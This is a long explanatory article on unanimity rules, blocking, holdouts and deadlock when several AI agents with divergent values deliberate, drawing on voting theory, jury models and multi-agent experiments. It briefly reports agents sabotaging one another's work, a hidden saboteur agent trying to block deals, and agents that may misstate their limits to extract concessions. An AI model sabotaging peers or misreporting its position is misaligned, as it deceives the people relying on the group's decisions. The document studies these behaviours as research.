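# Unanimity Rules and Blocking in Deliberation Among AI Agents with Different Values

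## What a unanimity rule asks of a group of AI agents

A unanimity rule lets a group act only when every member accepts the proposal. Developers sometimes impose this rule when they set several AI agents to work on one decision. An agent here is a language model that speaks and votes in the group and has a prompt and usually a role. Agreement is harder when the agents have divergent values, meaning that their prompts, roles or training lead them to disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and not just about facts.

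The managers of a town library might ask three agents to divide next year's $100,000 budget. One agent's prompt prioritizes long opening hours, another's prioritizes building repairs, and the third's prioritizes a cash reserve. No money can be spent until all three accept the same budget. The hours agent proposes $60,000 for opening hours, $30,000 for repairs and $10,000 for the reserve. The repairs agent accepts, but the reserve agent refuses because its prompt requires at least $20,000 in reserve. The hours agent then moves $10,000 from opening hours to the reserve, and all three accept. They could agree only because the ranges of budgets they could accept happened to overlap.

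### One cycle of deliberation

The library's agents made a proposal, commented on it, voted, revised it and stopped. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, built a negotiation game with much the same steps, though a deal needs only four votes out of five. A company, the ministry that funds it, local communities and advocacy groups bargain over five issues in a project, such as budget, location and compensation. Each party has private scores for the options and a private minimum score, below which it should refuse a deal.

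The parties take turns proposing a deal. The proposer chooses an option on every issue and gives a public argument for the deal. Every other party then accepts or rejects it and gives a public reason. Voters see the deal and the recent history but not one another's votes, so no party can wait to see how the others vote. If the deal fails, the turn passes to the next proposer, who can use those reasons to write a different one.

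An orchestrating program, which is ordinary software, controls the rest. It decides what text each agent receives, assigns turns, counts votes, declares the result and enforces the round cap, the maximum number of rounds before deliberation stops. Because the first deal to pass ends the game, the order of proposals can determine which of several acceptable deals the group adopts.

The program also cannot check whether a vote to accept was sensible. Groups running GPT-5.4-Mini without its reasoning mode reached agreement in 99.5% of games, even though one party in each game was secretly trying to prevent a deal. In 67.8% of those agreements, however, Sarker and colleagues found that a party had accepted a deal worth less than its own minimum. With reasoning switched on, the figure fell to 14.7%.

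Other designs divide control differently. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes the older game that one builds on, which has no vote. Six parties talk for 24 rounds, then the party behind the project writes a final deal, and the program checks it against the private minimums. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents with its own legislature, puts "clerk" agents in charge of each stage, requires at least five sponsors for a proposal, and allows up to three rounds of discussion in random speaking order. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents in simulated games could each propose up to two rules every ten turns, and a majority vote made a rule binding on everyone's later play. A designer can also add a mediator, an agent that drafts or revises proposals for the group but does not vote.

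### Thresholds, blocks and what happens without a decision

The threshold is the number of agents, q out of n, that must accept a proposal before it passes. A unanimity rule sets q = n. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared three thresholds: more than 50% of the agents, more than 66%, and all of them. Their groups had three agents, so the two lower thresholds both required two agents (66.7%), and only unanimity required more than a simple majority.

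A block is a refusal that is enough to stop a proposal under the rule in force, so whether a refusal blocks depends on the rule and sometimes on who refuses. Under the library's rule, any single refusal blocks. In the four-out-of-five game, it takes two. The game by Abdelnabi and colleagues requires agreement from five of the six parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, so either of those two can block alone, but an environmental group cannot. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tests a stricter "hard-veto" form of unanimity, in which one veto rejects the proposal and no discussion follows, so the library's first budget would have been rejected for good under that rule.

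An agent stands aside when it disagrees with a proposal but doesn't block it. The reserve agent could have recorded that $10,000 was too little and still let the budget pass. Agents can do this only if the ballot includes the option. If they may answer only "accept" or "reject", as in the game by Sarker and colleagues, an agent with a mild objection has to either endorse the deal or vote against it. An agent that keeps refusing after all the others have agreed is called a holdout.

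The default outcome is what happens if the group reaches no decision. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulation of politics, a committee bargains with a government bureau over its budget. If they approve no budget within five rounds, the measures concerned get no funding that year, which the prompt describes as the worst outcome for both sides. (The committee's chair decides after hearing the members, so this is an example of a default but not of unanimity.) Other designs give each party its own default. In the project games, a party that signs no deal usually receives a sum equal to its private minimum. In the version by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a saboteur scores more from failure than from any deal, so it loses nothing by refusing. If the library's default were last year's budget, and that budget had a large reserve, the reserve agent would also have little to lose by refusing.

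A fallback rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that the group uses to decide the matter when it does not meet the main threshold. This is different from a default. An example of a fallback rule is a two-out-of-three vote after the tenth round.

Deadlock is a state in which no proposal can pass and further rounds change nothing. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) deliberately creates one to waste the computing budget of automated scams. It gives three agents of equal standing acceptance criteria that no answer can satisfy together, so the exchange ends only when an outside limit stops it. Most deadlocks are harder to recognise. Tillmann (2025) observes in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that almost every system has a round cap, and a group that reaches the cap may have been permanently stuck or may have needed only one more revision to agree.

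Computer scientists also use "deadlock" in a narrower sense. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes two models that exchange verdicts on a medical diagnosis until they agree or reach a round limit, and proves the workflow "deadlock-free". This means that no step leaves the program waiting forever for a message, but the two models can still disagree at the round limit.

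### Three meanings of "consensus"

Human groups have long used such rules. Quakers look for a decision the whole meeting can unite behind. A clerk states the sense of the discussion, and a member who disagrees may stand aside or, in some groups, block. Activist movements in the United States adopted the practice in the 1960s and 1970s, often limiting the grounds on which a member may block. American criminal juries must be unanimous to convict, while a jury in England and Wales may convict with up to two members dissenting.

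These traditions already contain two standards. Unanimity means that everyone supports the proposal. Consent means that nobody blocks it, which leaves room for members who stand aside. The two are equivalent only when the ballot offers no options besides "yes" and "no". Tillmann notes that it is sometimes unclear whether papers on AI agents mean the same thing by consensus, and his own definition covers both standards: no one disagrees or, "even better", everyone explicitly agrees. Kaesberg and colleagues use the word more loosely still, writing of "majority consensus" where people in a meeting would say "majority".

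In distributed computing, consensus means that separate machines settle on one value although some of them may fail. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list the classical requirements:

- validity: a value that a working machine decides on must have come from a working machine;
- agreement: no two working machines decide on different values;
- termination: every working machine decides eventually.

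None of this requires that the value be good or that any machine prefer it. The central result, as restated in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), is that if every machine can message every other, an algorithm can guarantee agreement among N machines, B of them misbehaving, exactly when N ≥ 3B + 1. A group of four can therefore tolerate one misbehaving machine, but a group of three can't. The guarantee covers machines that follow a fixed algorithm. Prompted language models can fail to agree even when far fewer machines misbehave than the limit allows.

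Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, measured how often groups of AI agents fail to agree. In each run, 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on a single number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no stake in the outcome. A run stopped when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds, and it succeeded only if all the agents then held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. With no saboteurs present, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most failures were timeouts. The models were small, and the larger, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs against 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, so current frontier models may well find the task easy. Still, these agents had nothing to disagree about and often ran out of rounds, so a failure to agree is not by itself evidence of a conflict of values.

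### Where divergent values come from

The simplest source of difference between agents is an assigned persona, a line in the prompt that gives the agent a background, a temperament or a position to defend. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of debate among language models, which described 151 distinct set-ups. In 53.6% of the set-ups, at least two agents had different personas. However, the survey cites work in which distinct personas alone did not reliably produce distinct reasoning. An agent told to argue for the prosecution also has a side to take, which is not quite the same as having a view of what outcome would be good.

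A specialised role can do more to set agents against each other, because it comes with a task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite one piece of software in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. The copies began to sabotage one another's work. They differed only in their instructions, so incompatible instructions were enough to cause the conflict. There was no voting rule, but some runs ended in a truce, which required all three to agree. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended that way, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

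Training is another source of differences. Agents may weigh the same considerations differently if they are built on different underlying models or if their developers tuned them on different people's judgements. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose general support agents learned from one group of raters to verify a customer's identity first, while its technical agents learned from another group to help at once. Of the surveyed debates, 27.8% mixed different models within one group, generally to try to get better answers rather than to study values.

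Finally, agents may answer to different principals. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) define a principal in *MPAC* as the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and to which it is accountable. In one of their examples, three agents plan a family trip, each for a different relative, and must choose between camping and a boutique hotel and divide a shared budget. The library's managers can overrule their three agents, but nobody can overrule the family's agents as a group, because no relative has authority over another's agent. Qian and colleagues point out that the remaining options are mutual agreement, an arbitration policy settled beforehand, or an arbiter everyone has accepted. A unanimity rule is most justified in this situation, but a deadlock is also hardest to resolve.

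### Why discussion may leave a disagreement about values in place

Ruan and colleagues give an example of a factual disagreement. Three agents must continue a sequence of numbers. Two answer 17, and one, which has noticed that the numbers are primes, answers 13. The agents exchange their reasoning, the two find their mistake, and all three answer 13. A majority vote in the opening round would have chosen 17. The paper also reports movement towards the right answer on a broad test of knowledge. After seeing other models' answers, the small model Llama 3.1-8B went from 43% correct to 79%, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 went only from 62% to 63%. Some of that gain may come from copying rather than insight, but either way there was a right answer for the group to move towards.

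Suppose the library's agents share everything they know and agree on what the roof will cost, how many people visit on Sunday evenings and how likely a bad year is. The reserve agent still prefers security in a bad year to longer hours in a good one, and its reasoning contains no error. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) similarly points out that even a complete statement of people's preferences leaves open how to combine them. Say two parties rate plan A at 10 and 3, and plan B at 6 and 6. Adding the ratings favours A, by 13 to 12, while protecting whoever does worst favours B, and no further fact about the plans decides between the two methods. A unanimity rule avoids having to pick one, since each party judges the result for itself, but it gives the parties no way to decide when one holds out for A and the other for B.

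Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values are harder to separate in practice. Many apparent disagreements about priorities depend on a forecast, and the repairs agent might give way if it learned that the roof would last another ten years. Factual disputes can also persist when there is little evidence, and an agent may drop a value-based objection only because the others have outvoted it. Discussion is still worthwhile among agents with different values because it can resolve their factual disagreements, but it won't reliably lead to full agreement.

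### How common the rule is

A minority of debate set-ups require unanimity. A survey by Motger and colleagues found 97 that specified how the debate reaches a decision. Of these, 46.4% used majority vote and 20.6% used consensus, which the survey defines as deliberation until all agents converge on a single answer, usually with a limit on the number of rounds. In the rest, a judge weighed the arguments (13.4%), or the system scored the candidate answers (10.3%), weighted the votes (5.2%) or averaged numerical answers (4.1%).

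These shares describe research published up to July 2025, when the survey's search ended, and are weak evidence about commercial products. The research is also mostly on general knowledge, mathematics and logic, where agents may differ in persona but all seek the same correct answer. Unanimity among agents with different goals is therefore rarer than the 20.6% figure suggests, probably much rarer.

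## Why unanimous agreement is harder to reach than majority agreement

If q of n agents must accept a proposal, n − q + 1 refusals are enough to block it. A group of 12 that needs seven acceptances can go ahead despite five refusals. If it needs 10, it can go ahead despite two, and under a unanimity rule a single refusal stops it.

Suppose each of the 12 agents accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All 12 accept with probability 0.9^12, or about 0.28. At least 10 accept with probability 0.89 (0.23 for exactly 10, 0.38 for exactly 11 and 0.28 for all 12). For unanimity to succeed as often as the 10-of-12 rule, each agent would have to accept with probability of about 0.99.

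If the agents vote again each round with the same chances, regardless of earlier votes, the expected number of rounds to reach agreement is one divided by the chance of success in a round. That is about 3.5 rounds under unanimity and 1.1 under the 10-of-12 rule, although measured deliberation times also depend on what agents say between votes. Unanimity is also less likely in larger groups. Three such agents agree unanimously with probability 0.73, and 25 of them with probability 0.07. Berdoz and colleagues similarly found that agreement in their number-choosing game became less reliable as groups grew.

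### When agents vote alike

Votes are rarely independent. Twelve copies of one model that read the same text might all accept or all refuse. If they accept 90% of proposals as a bloc, a proposal passes with probability 0.9 under any threshold, so unanimity is no harder to reach than a majority. Correlation makes unanimity easier to reach because it concentrates the refusals in fewer proposals.

Even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were right on 29% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation φ carry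 as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, which comes to 2.2 for this panel. This overlap may not fade as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors.

A correlation of 0.39 would change the 12-agent example a good deal. If each agent still accepts 90% of proposals, unanimity succeeds with probability of about 0.67 and the 10-of-12 rule with about 0.83. (This uses a beta-binomial distribution, in which the agents' shared chance of accepting varies from one proposal to the next.)

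Giving agents on the same model different personas only partly reduces the correlation between their judgments. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an advocate, a domain expert and a skeptic checked whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The skeptic was more independent, and the correlation between its errors and the advocate's fell to 0.29 and 0.38 on two harder datasets. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), 40 simulated characters at a time each chose a reaction to an event without seeing the others' choices. They tended to choose the same option, usually the "rationally correct" one, but did so least in a scenario that involved a trade-off.

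Agents can also lose the opinions they were assigned. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents, running on small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, opinions spread evenly on both sides of contested topics. When agents saw only their own earlier replies, the variance in their opinions fell by an average of 44% over ten rounds. It usually fell further when they read one another's replies, and in 53 runs every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side.

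Reading one another's views just before a vote has a similar effect. The agents in *POIROT* (2026) voted on which of them had caused a failure. Depending on the model and task, 0–39% of votes were unanimous when the agents voted separately, compared with 30–79% after they had read each other's self-assessments. On one task, a simulated trading firm, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with each of two models, so the extra agreement was often on the wrong culprit.

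None of these tasks gave the agents opposing interests. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) had one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. With Qwen3-Next-80B in all three roles, 83 of the 120 offers would have left one group worse off than no deal, and that group's representative voted no every time. Copies of a model will vote differently if their instructions clearly conflict, so correlation probably does less to help agents with different values reach unanimity than the figures for factual errors suggest.

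### Agents that will never accept

Under a unanimity rule, more rounds help only if every agent might eventually accept. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being one that never will, perhaps because its prompt contains a condition that no available proposal can meet. The probability that a group of 12 has no such agent is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. In the other 46% of groups, unanimity is impossible no matter how many rounds are held. The 10-of-12 rule can still be met with two such agents, and 98% of groups have two or fewer.

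For a group of 12, the assumptions so far give these probabilities:

| Acceptances needed | Refusals that block | Proposal passes, independent votes | Proposal passes, correlated votes | Few enough permanent refusers for any proposal to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

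Much of the difficulty of reaching unanimity comes from needing the last vote. If votes are independent, requiring 11 acceptances instead of 12 more than doubles the chance that a proposal passes.

A run of failed votes is also evidence that the group is stuck. Suppose each agent that can accept does so independently with probability 0.9 in each round. Under unanimity, the probability that the group contains a permanent refuser rises from 46% to 82% after five failed rounds and to 96% after ten. A developer with rough estimates of these rates could use them to set a maximum number of rounds.

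### Ranges that overlap in pairs but not all together

Agents with divergent values tend to refuse the same things every round. Suppose the library's three agents must decide how much of the budget to spend on repairs. The hours agent will accept $20,000 to $50,000, the reserve agent $40,000 to $70,000, and the repairs agent $55,000 to $90,000.

The hours and reserve agents could agree on anything from 40 to 50, and the reserve and repairs agents on anything from 55 to 70, so a budget can pass under a two-out-of-three rule. No figure suits all three, because the hours agent won't accept more than 50 and the repairs agent won't accept less than 55. As long as those ranges stay fixed, the agents will deadlock under a unanimity rule however long they talk.

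When agents must agree on a single number and each accepts a range, some number suits them all exactly when the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. Any deadlock can therefore be traced to two agents whose ranges share no number. This isn't true of choices with several parts. If one agent would accept plans X and Y, another Y and Z, and a third X and Z, every pair can agree on a plan, but no plan suits all three.

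If the hours agent's range extended to 60, any figure from 55 to 60 would suit everyone. A worse default outcome could extend it, because an agent that is free to weigh its options accepts anything it likes at least as much as the default. If the default is last year's budget, with the usual opening hours, the hours agent may see no reason to go above 50. If the library instead has to close until the agents agree, the hours agent may prefer spending 60 on repairs to closing.

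But a worse default helps only if it is worse for the agent whose limit is preventing agreement. Making it worse only for the reserve agent would widen the range of figures that agent accepts, which wasn't the obstacle. A worse default would also do nothing if the hours agent's prompt set 50 as an absolute limit. And a figure that becomes acceptable in this way is no better for the library than before, since only the penalty for refusing it has changed.

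### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

A two-out-of-three rule would have given the library a budget, but that budget might have allocated 70 to repairs, far more than the hours agent could accept. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how rational people would choose a constitution.

The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs that a person expects from a voting rule. The first is the cost of decisions that go against that person, which falls as the voting threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because each person can then block any decision that would harm them. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the threshold, and very steeply near unanimity. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

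On this account, a simple majority has no special status, and a group should use different thresholds for different decisions. For example, a person might rationally insist on near unanimity for decisions that could take away someone's property. The argument depends on people choosing the rule before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. An agent whose prompt already fixes its priorities may have a good idea of which side it will be on, so the calculation fits the developer or the principals better than the agents.

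Ali's experiments show the drawbacks of both rules. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the three groups' interests conflicted, each with two versions of the discussion, giving 24 final votes under each rule. Each game offered eight plans, exactly one of which would have left every group better off than no deal. Majority rule passed 15 offers, all of which made one group worse off. Unanimity passed two, both of which benefited everyone. The other 22 votes under unanimity ended with no deal, even though a plan that would have benefited everyone was available.

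Most of those failures happened before the vote. Under unanimity, the agent with the final offer put the mutually beneficial plan on the ballot in only two of the 24 cases, and the other two representatives never nominated it. In one of the later games with Qwen, failing to reach a deal was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second refused. Another plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the first group more than the requested plan and left all three groups better off than with no deal.

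Ali then showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. The number of games that ended in a deal benefiting everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. A proposer picking at random would have offered such a plan about as often, since two of the four plans in these games benefited everyone. So a large part of the difficulty of reaching unanimous agreement here came from poor proposals by models that are no longer the strongest available, and a better proposer might have avoided much of it.

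Divergent values raise both of Buchanan and Tullock's costs. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they argue that a like-minded community can work under a rule close to unanimity but has less need of it. Members of a divided community have more to fear from being overruled, and they also find it harder to agree. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that divided communities should make fewer decisions collectively. The library's managers could do this by giving each agent a fixed sum to spend on its own priority and requiring agreement only on the rest.

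### Why a holdout may delay

Near-unanimous agreement is hard to reach partly because each member can gain by withholding consent. Buchanan and Tullock compare each voter under unanimity to a monopolist, since nobody else can supply that voter's consent. Such a voter can demand most of the deal's benefit in exchange for agreeing. Under a lower threshold, the others can seek someone else's consent instead. In the 12-agent example with independent votes, the probability that seven particular agents all accept is 0.48, while the probability that at least seven of the 12 accept is above 0.99.

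Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a planning rule in some American towns that lets 20% of nearby property owners block a change in land use. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn could hold out for nearly all of the project's value. When blocking takes 20% of owners, a stubborn owner who refuses an offer of compensation risks finding too few others to join the protest.

The library's agents face the same incentive once the hours agent will accept up to 60. Any figure from 55 to 60 is better for all three than the default, but the hours agent would rather have 55 and the repairs agent 60. Each can hold out for the other to move, and each has a reason to misstate its limit. The repairs agent might claim it cannot accept less than 60. If neither agent's prompt penalizes further rounds, they lose nothing by waiting until the round cap, but if both wait too long, the group gets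 the default. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the reserve agent could end the standoff by settling with either of them.

Buchanan and Tullock expect rational bargainers to eventually reach an efficient agreement, because the gains remain available after each failed attempt. They also think bargaining in a large group could take more time and effort than those gains are worth. Their optimism is less relevant to AI agents when rounds are capped, since deliberation may end before they agree. Ali's games can't show whether language models hold out for better offers, because each game had a single final offer and no voter could expect a better one by refusing. In the final set of games, all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed.

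### Voting against one's own evidence

A unanimity rule can distort votes even when everyone wants the same thing. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) with a model of a jury whose members all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each juror privately receives an imperfect piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to guilt or innocence. The jurors vote without talking, and a single vote to acquit means acquittal.

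In a jury of 12 that must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset and each juror receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. Each guilty signal then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each innocent signal divides them by 4. If the others vote according to their signals, a juror with an innocent signal can change the verdict only when the other 11 signals are all guilty. The odds of guilt are then 4^10, or about a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict despite the innocent signal.

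Every juror can reason like this, so a vote to convict stops being reliable evidence of a guilty signal. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, jurors with innocent signals sometimes vote to convict. If jurors want to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting, those with innocent signals vote to convict 58% of the time, and the jury convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and 35% of guilty ones. Under a 7-of-12 rule, voting honestly is an equilibrium, and the jury convicts 0.4% of the innocent and 98% of the guilty. Unanimity therefore makes both kinds of error more common, although it is usually justified as a way to protect the innocent.

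In the laboratory experiment *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many subjects under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own signals pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that unanimity isn't inferior in general, and that its performance depends on how informative the strongest signals of innocence are. For example, a juror with near-certain evidence of the defendant's alibi should vote to acquit however the other 11 vote.

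Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (published in 2000), replied that the model leaves out mistrials and discussion, which are both features of real juries. Povilonis (2026) explains in *Nonunanimous Aquittals* that 49 American states require unanimity in serious criminal cases to acquit as well as to convict, and that a split jury leads to a mistrial. Voting to convict is then risky for a juror with an innocent signal, because it causes a mistrial if the other 11 want to acquit. Given that signal, the other 11 are about four times as likely to have all seen innocent signals as to have all seen guilty ones. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, the juror should vote honestly. A group of AI agents that needs unanimity for either of two answers is like these juries, whereas one that treats any disagreement as a rejection is closer to the original model.

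Coughlan models discussion as a straw poll before the binding vote. If the jurors have the same standard of proof, they can report their signals honestly, see the totals and then all vote for the verdict the evidence supports. Under these conditions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

Gerardi and Yariv (2007) showed in *Deliberative Voting* that if jurors can discuss a case in any form before voting, every threshold except unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. Under these other rules, jurors can agree on a verdict during discussion and all vote for it, and no one gains by defecting because one vote can't change the result. Under unanimity, one vote can change the verdict, so some of those outcomes are no longer stable. Any outcome that discussion makes possible under unanimity is also possible under the other rules, but the finding doesn't predict which outcome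 a group will reach.

The reasoning that leads jurors to vote against their evidence depends on a shared goal. All 12 want to know whether the defendant is guilty, and each can learn something about that from the other 11 votes. An agent learns much less when an agent with different values accepts a proposal. If the repairs agent accepts a budget, the reserve agent learns that repairs have enough money, but that is no reason to think the reserve is large enough. The result is therefore more relevant to a panel of agents looking for errors in the same piece of software than to agents dividing a budget.

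Members with different standards may also misreport what they know. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe a jury of three in which two members would convict only if all three signals pointed to guilt, while the third would convict if at least one did. Suppose the third juror has an innocent signal. In a straw poll under unanimity, that juror's report matters only if the other two have guilty signals. In that case, the third juror wants a conviction and does better by lying. Lying is safe because the juror can still vote to acquit in the binding vote.

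Under majority rule, honesty can be the better choice for a juror who is unsure of the others' standards, because a lie might persuade the other two to convict when the juror would rather acquit. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that unanimity supports fully honest discussion only if members know they would always prefer the same option given the same facts, a condition that agents with divergent values don't meet. However, the proof assumes that members cannot verify one another's reports, and agents that can show each other the original documents have less opportunity to mislead.

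## How the threshold changes the length and result of deliberation

When agents are all looking for the same right answer, a unanimity rule makes deliberation a little longer and barely changes the result. Kaesberg and colleagues tested this by running discussions of the same questions under seven decision rules. Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), adds an eighth rule and a set of mathematics problems but otherwise describes the same experiments in more detail, so the paper and the thesis count as one piece of evidence.

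### Three agents and at most five rounds

Each group had three agents running on the same model, either the 8-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024). For each question, the model generated three expert personas, such as a choir conductor and a music journalist for a question about a concert hall. The questions came from existing tests of knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA), multi-step inference (StrategyQA), murder mysteries (MuSR) and reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0). The groups answered between 152 and 375 questions from each test three times, and each discussion lasted at most five rounds.

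Three of the rules were consensus rules, which required a majority, a supermajority or all of the agents to agree. The agents spoke in turn, and each said whether it agreed with the previous message. The discussion ended when enough agents in a row had agreed.

The other four were voting rules. The three agents had to talk for three rounds, then each wrote a final answer and voted on the answers. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided points among them, or approved as many as it liked. A tie led to another round and another vote.

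The thesis gives the share of discussions that ended in each round. These are the figures for four combinations of test and model:

| Test and model | Rule | Ended in round 1 | Ended by round 2 | Still going in round 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 8B | Majority | 80% | 94% | 0.5% | 53.2 |
| MMLU, 8B | Unanimity | 60% | 81% | 2.7% | 54.2 |
| StrategyQA, 8B | Majority | 61% | 91% | 0.7% | 59.9 |
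| StrategyQA, 8B | Unanimity | 30% | 73% | 2.2% | 58.8 |
| GPQA, 70B | Majority | 62% | 94% | 0% | 43.7 |
| GPQA, 70B | Unanimity | 34% | 80% | 0.8% | 45.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, 70B | Majority | 98% | 100% | 0% | 58.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, 70B | Unanimity | 87% | 98% | 0.2% | 56.7 |

Unanimity took longer than majority on every test with both models, but only by 0.1 to 0.6 of a round on average. On MMLU, the smaller model averaged 1.7 rounds under unanimity and 1.3 under majority.

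With three agents, the supermajority rule is the same as the majority rule, so the differences between their scores, which were as large as 3.9 points, are noise. Unanimity scored within 2.1 points of the average of the other two rules on every test except mathematics with the larger model, where it scored nearly 4 points lower. These results show little sign that the threshold affected accuracy.

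Ruan and colleagues found much the same with five agents, each running a different small model, working on olympiad mathematics. They varied how many matching answers were needed before the agents stopped, from one to five. Accepting the first answer to arrive took 17 seconds and was almost never right. Accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five answers had to match, but the average time rose by 26%, from 1,346 seconds for a majority of three to 1,695 for all five.

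### Why the agents agreed so quickly

Consensus groups finished sooner than voting groups partly because their rules allowed it. Kaesberg and colleagues report an average of 1.42 rounds for the consensus rules and 3.38 for the voting rules, and recommend consensus where a quick decision matters. But a voting group could not finish before the third round, even if all its members agreed. This minimum accounts for most of the gap, and most of the rest comes from approval voting, which often ended in ties. The other three voting rules averaged about 3.1 rounds on MMLU.

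The consensus procedure also favoured the first answer. Only the first agent had to write an answer from scratch. The next agent saw that answer and could accept it, improve it or propose another. Kaesberg observed that agents mostly tried to improve the first answer instead of using their own expertise.

In one discussion from the thesis, three agents discussed which local choir had sung at Southampton's Guildhall. The passage named two, the Southampton Philharmonic Choir and the Southampton Choral Society. The first agent chose the Philharmonic, and the other two agreed immediately. A unanimity rule would have ended the discussion there, but this group used voting, so the agents spent two more rounds repeating that they agreed. Then each wrote its final answer separately, and the choir conductor agent, which had agreed in every round, wrote "Southampton Choral Society".

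When Kaesberg and colleagues had all three agents write an answer before reading anyone else's, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points, and the agents' final answers were slightly less alike. Without this step, some of the early agreement probably came from agents going along with whoever spoke first.

Quick unanimity on these tests does not predict quick unanimity about values. The personas gave the agents different expertise but no conflicting interests. Every question had a correct answer, and an agent lost nothing by adopting another agent's answer. In Ali's bargaining games, where the agents had conflicting interests, nearly all of GPT-4.1's votes under unanimity failed. The debates over moral dilemmas discussed later are closer to disagreements about values than these tests are.

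### Questions that have no answer

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus rules suit knowledge questions and voting rules suit reasoning. With the smaller model, consensus scored 1.3 to 4.9 points higher on the three knowledge tests. Voting scored higher on the three reasoning tests, by 0.2 points on StrategyQA, 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 26.4 on the murder mysteries. (A summary list in Kaesberg's thesis states the conclusion the other way round, which contradicts the thesis's own results.)

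The largest of those gaps is misleading because the smaller model had trouble following the instructions for the murder mysteries, both alone and under the consensus rules. The larger model had no such trouble, and with that model consensus scored slightly higher than voting, 60.9% to 59.6%. Without the murder mysteries, the smaller model's average advantage from voting over consensus on reasoning tasks falls from 13.2 points to 6.7.

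The gap on SQuAD 2.0 is more robust, since it was about as large with the larger model. In this test, the agents get a passage and a question, and some of the questions have no answer in the passage. The test's designers wrote many of these to look answerable. In one passage, biodiversity supports drug discovery and the availability of medicinal resources, but the question is what supports drug discovery and the availability of *economic* resources. The agents in one discussion treated this question as answerable.

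Voting groups did better than consensus groups on answerable questions but worse on unanswerable ones. Among the consensus rules, the stricter ones tended to do best on the unanswerable questions. Kaesberg's explanation is that under a voting rule, one agent fooled by an unanswerable question puts a plausible wrong answer on the ballot, and the others may then vote for it. Under a consensus rule, several agents in a row have to endorse the wrong answer, and any of them might notice the problem.

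The usual argument for unanimity is that it gives more people a chance to catch a mistake. But these results would also appear if consensus groups were more likely to call any question unanswerable, which would raise their score on the unanswerable questions and lower it on the rest. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often each kind of group wrongly said that a question had no answer.

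### Agreement that dissolves in the next round

A group may appear to agree in one round and disagree in the next, as with the choir conductor's last-minute change. A program that stops at the first sign of agreement may therefore adopt an answer the agents were about to abandon.

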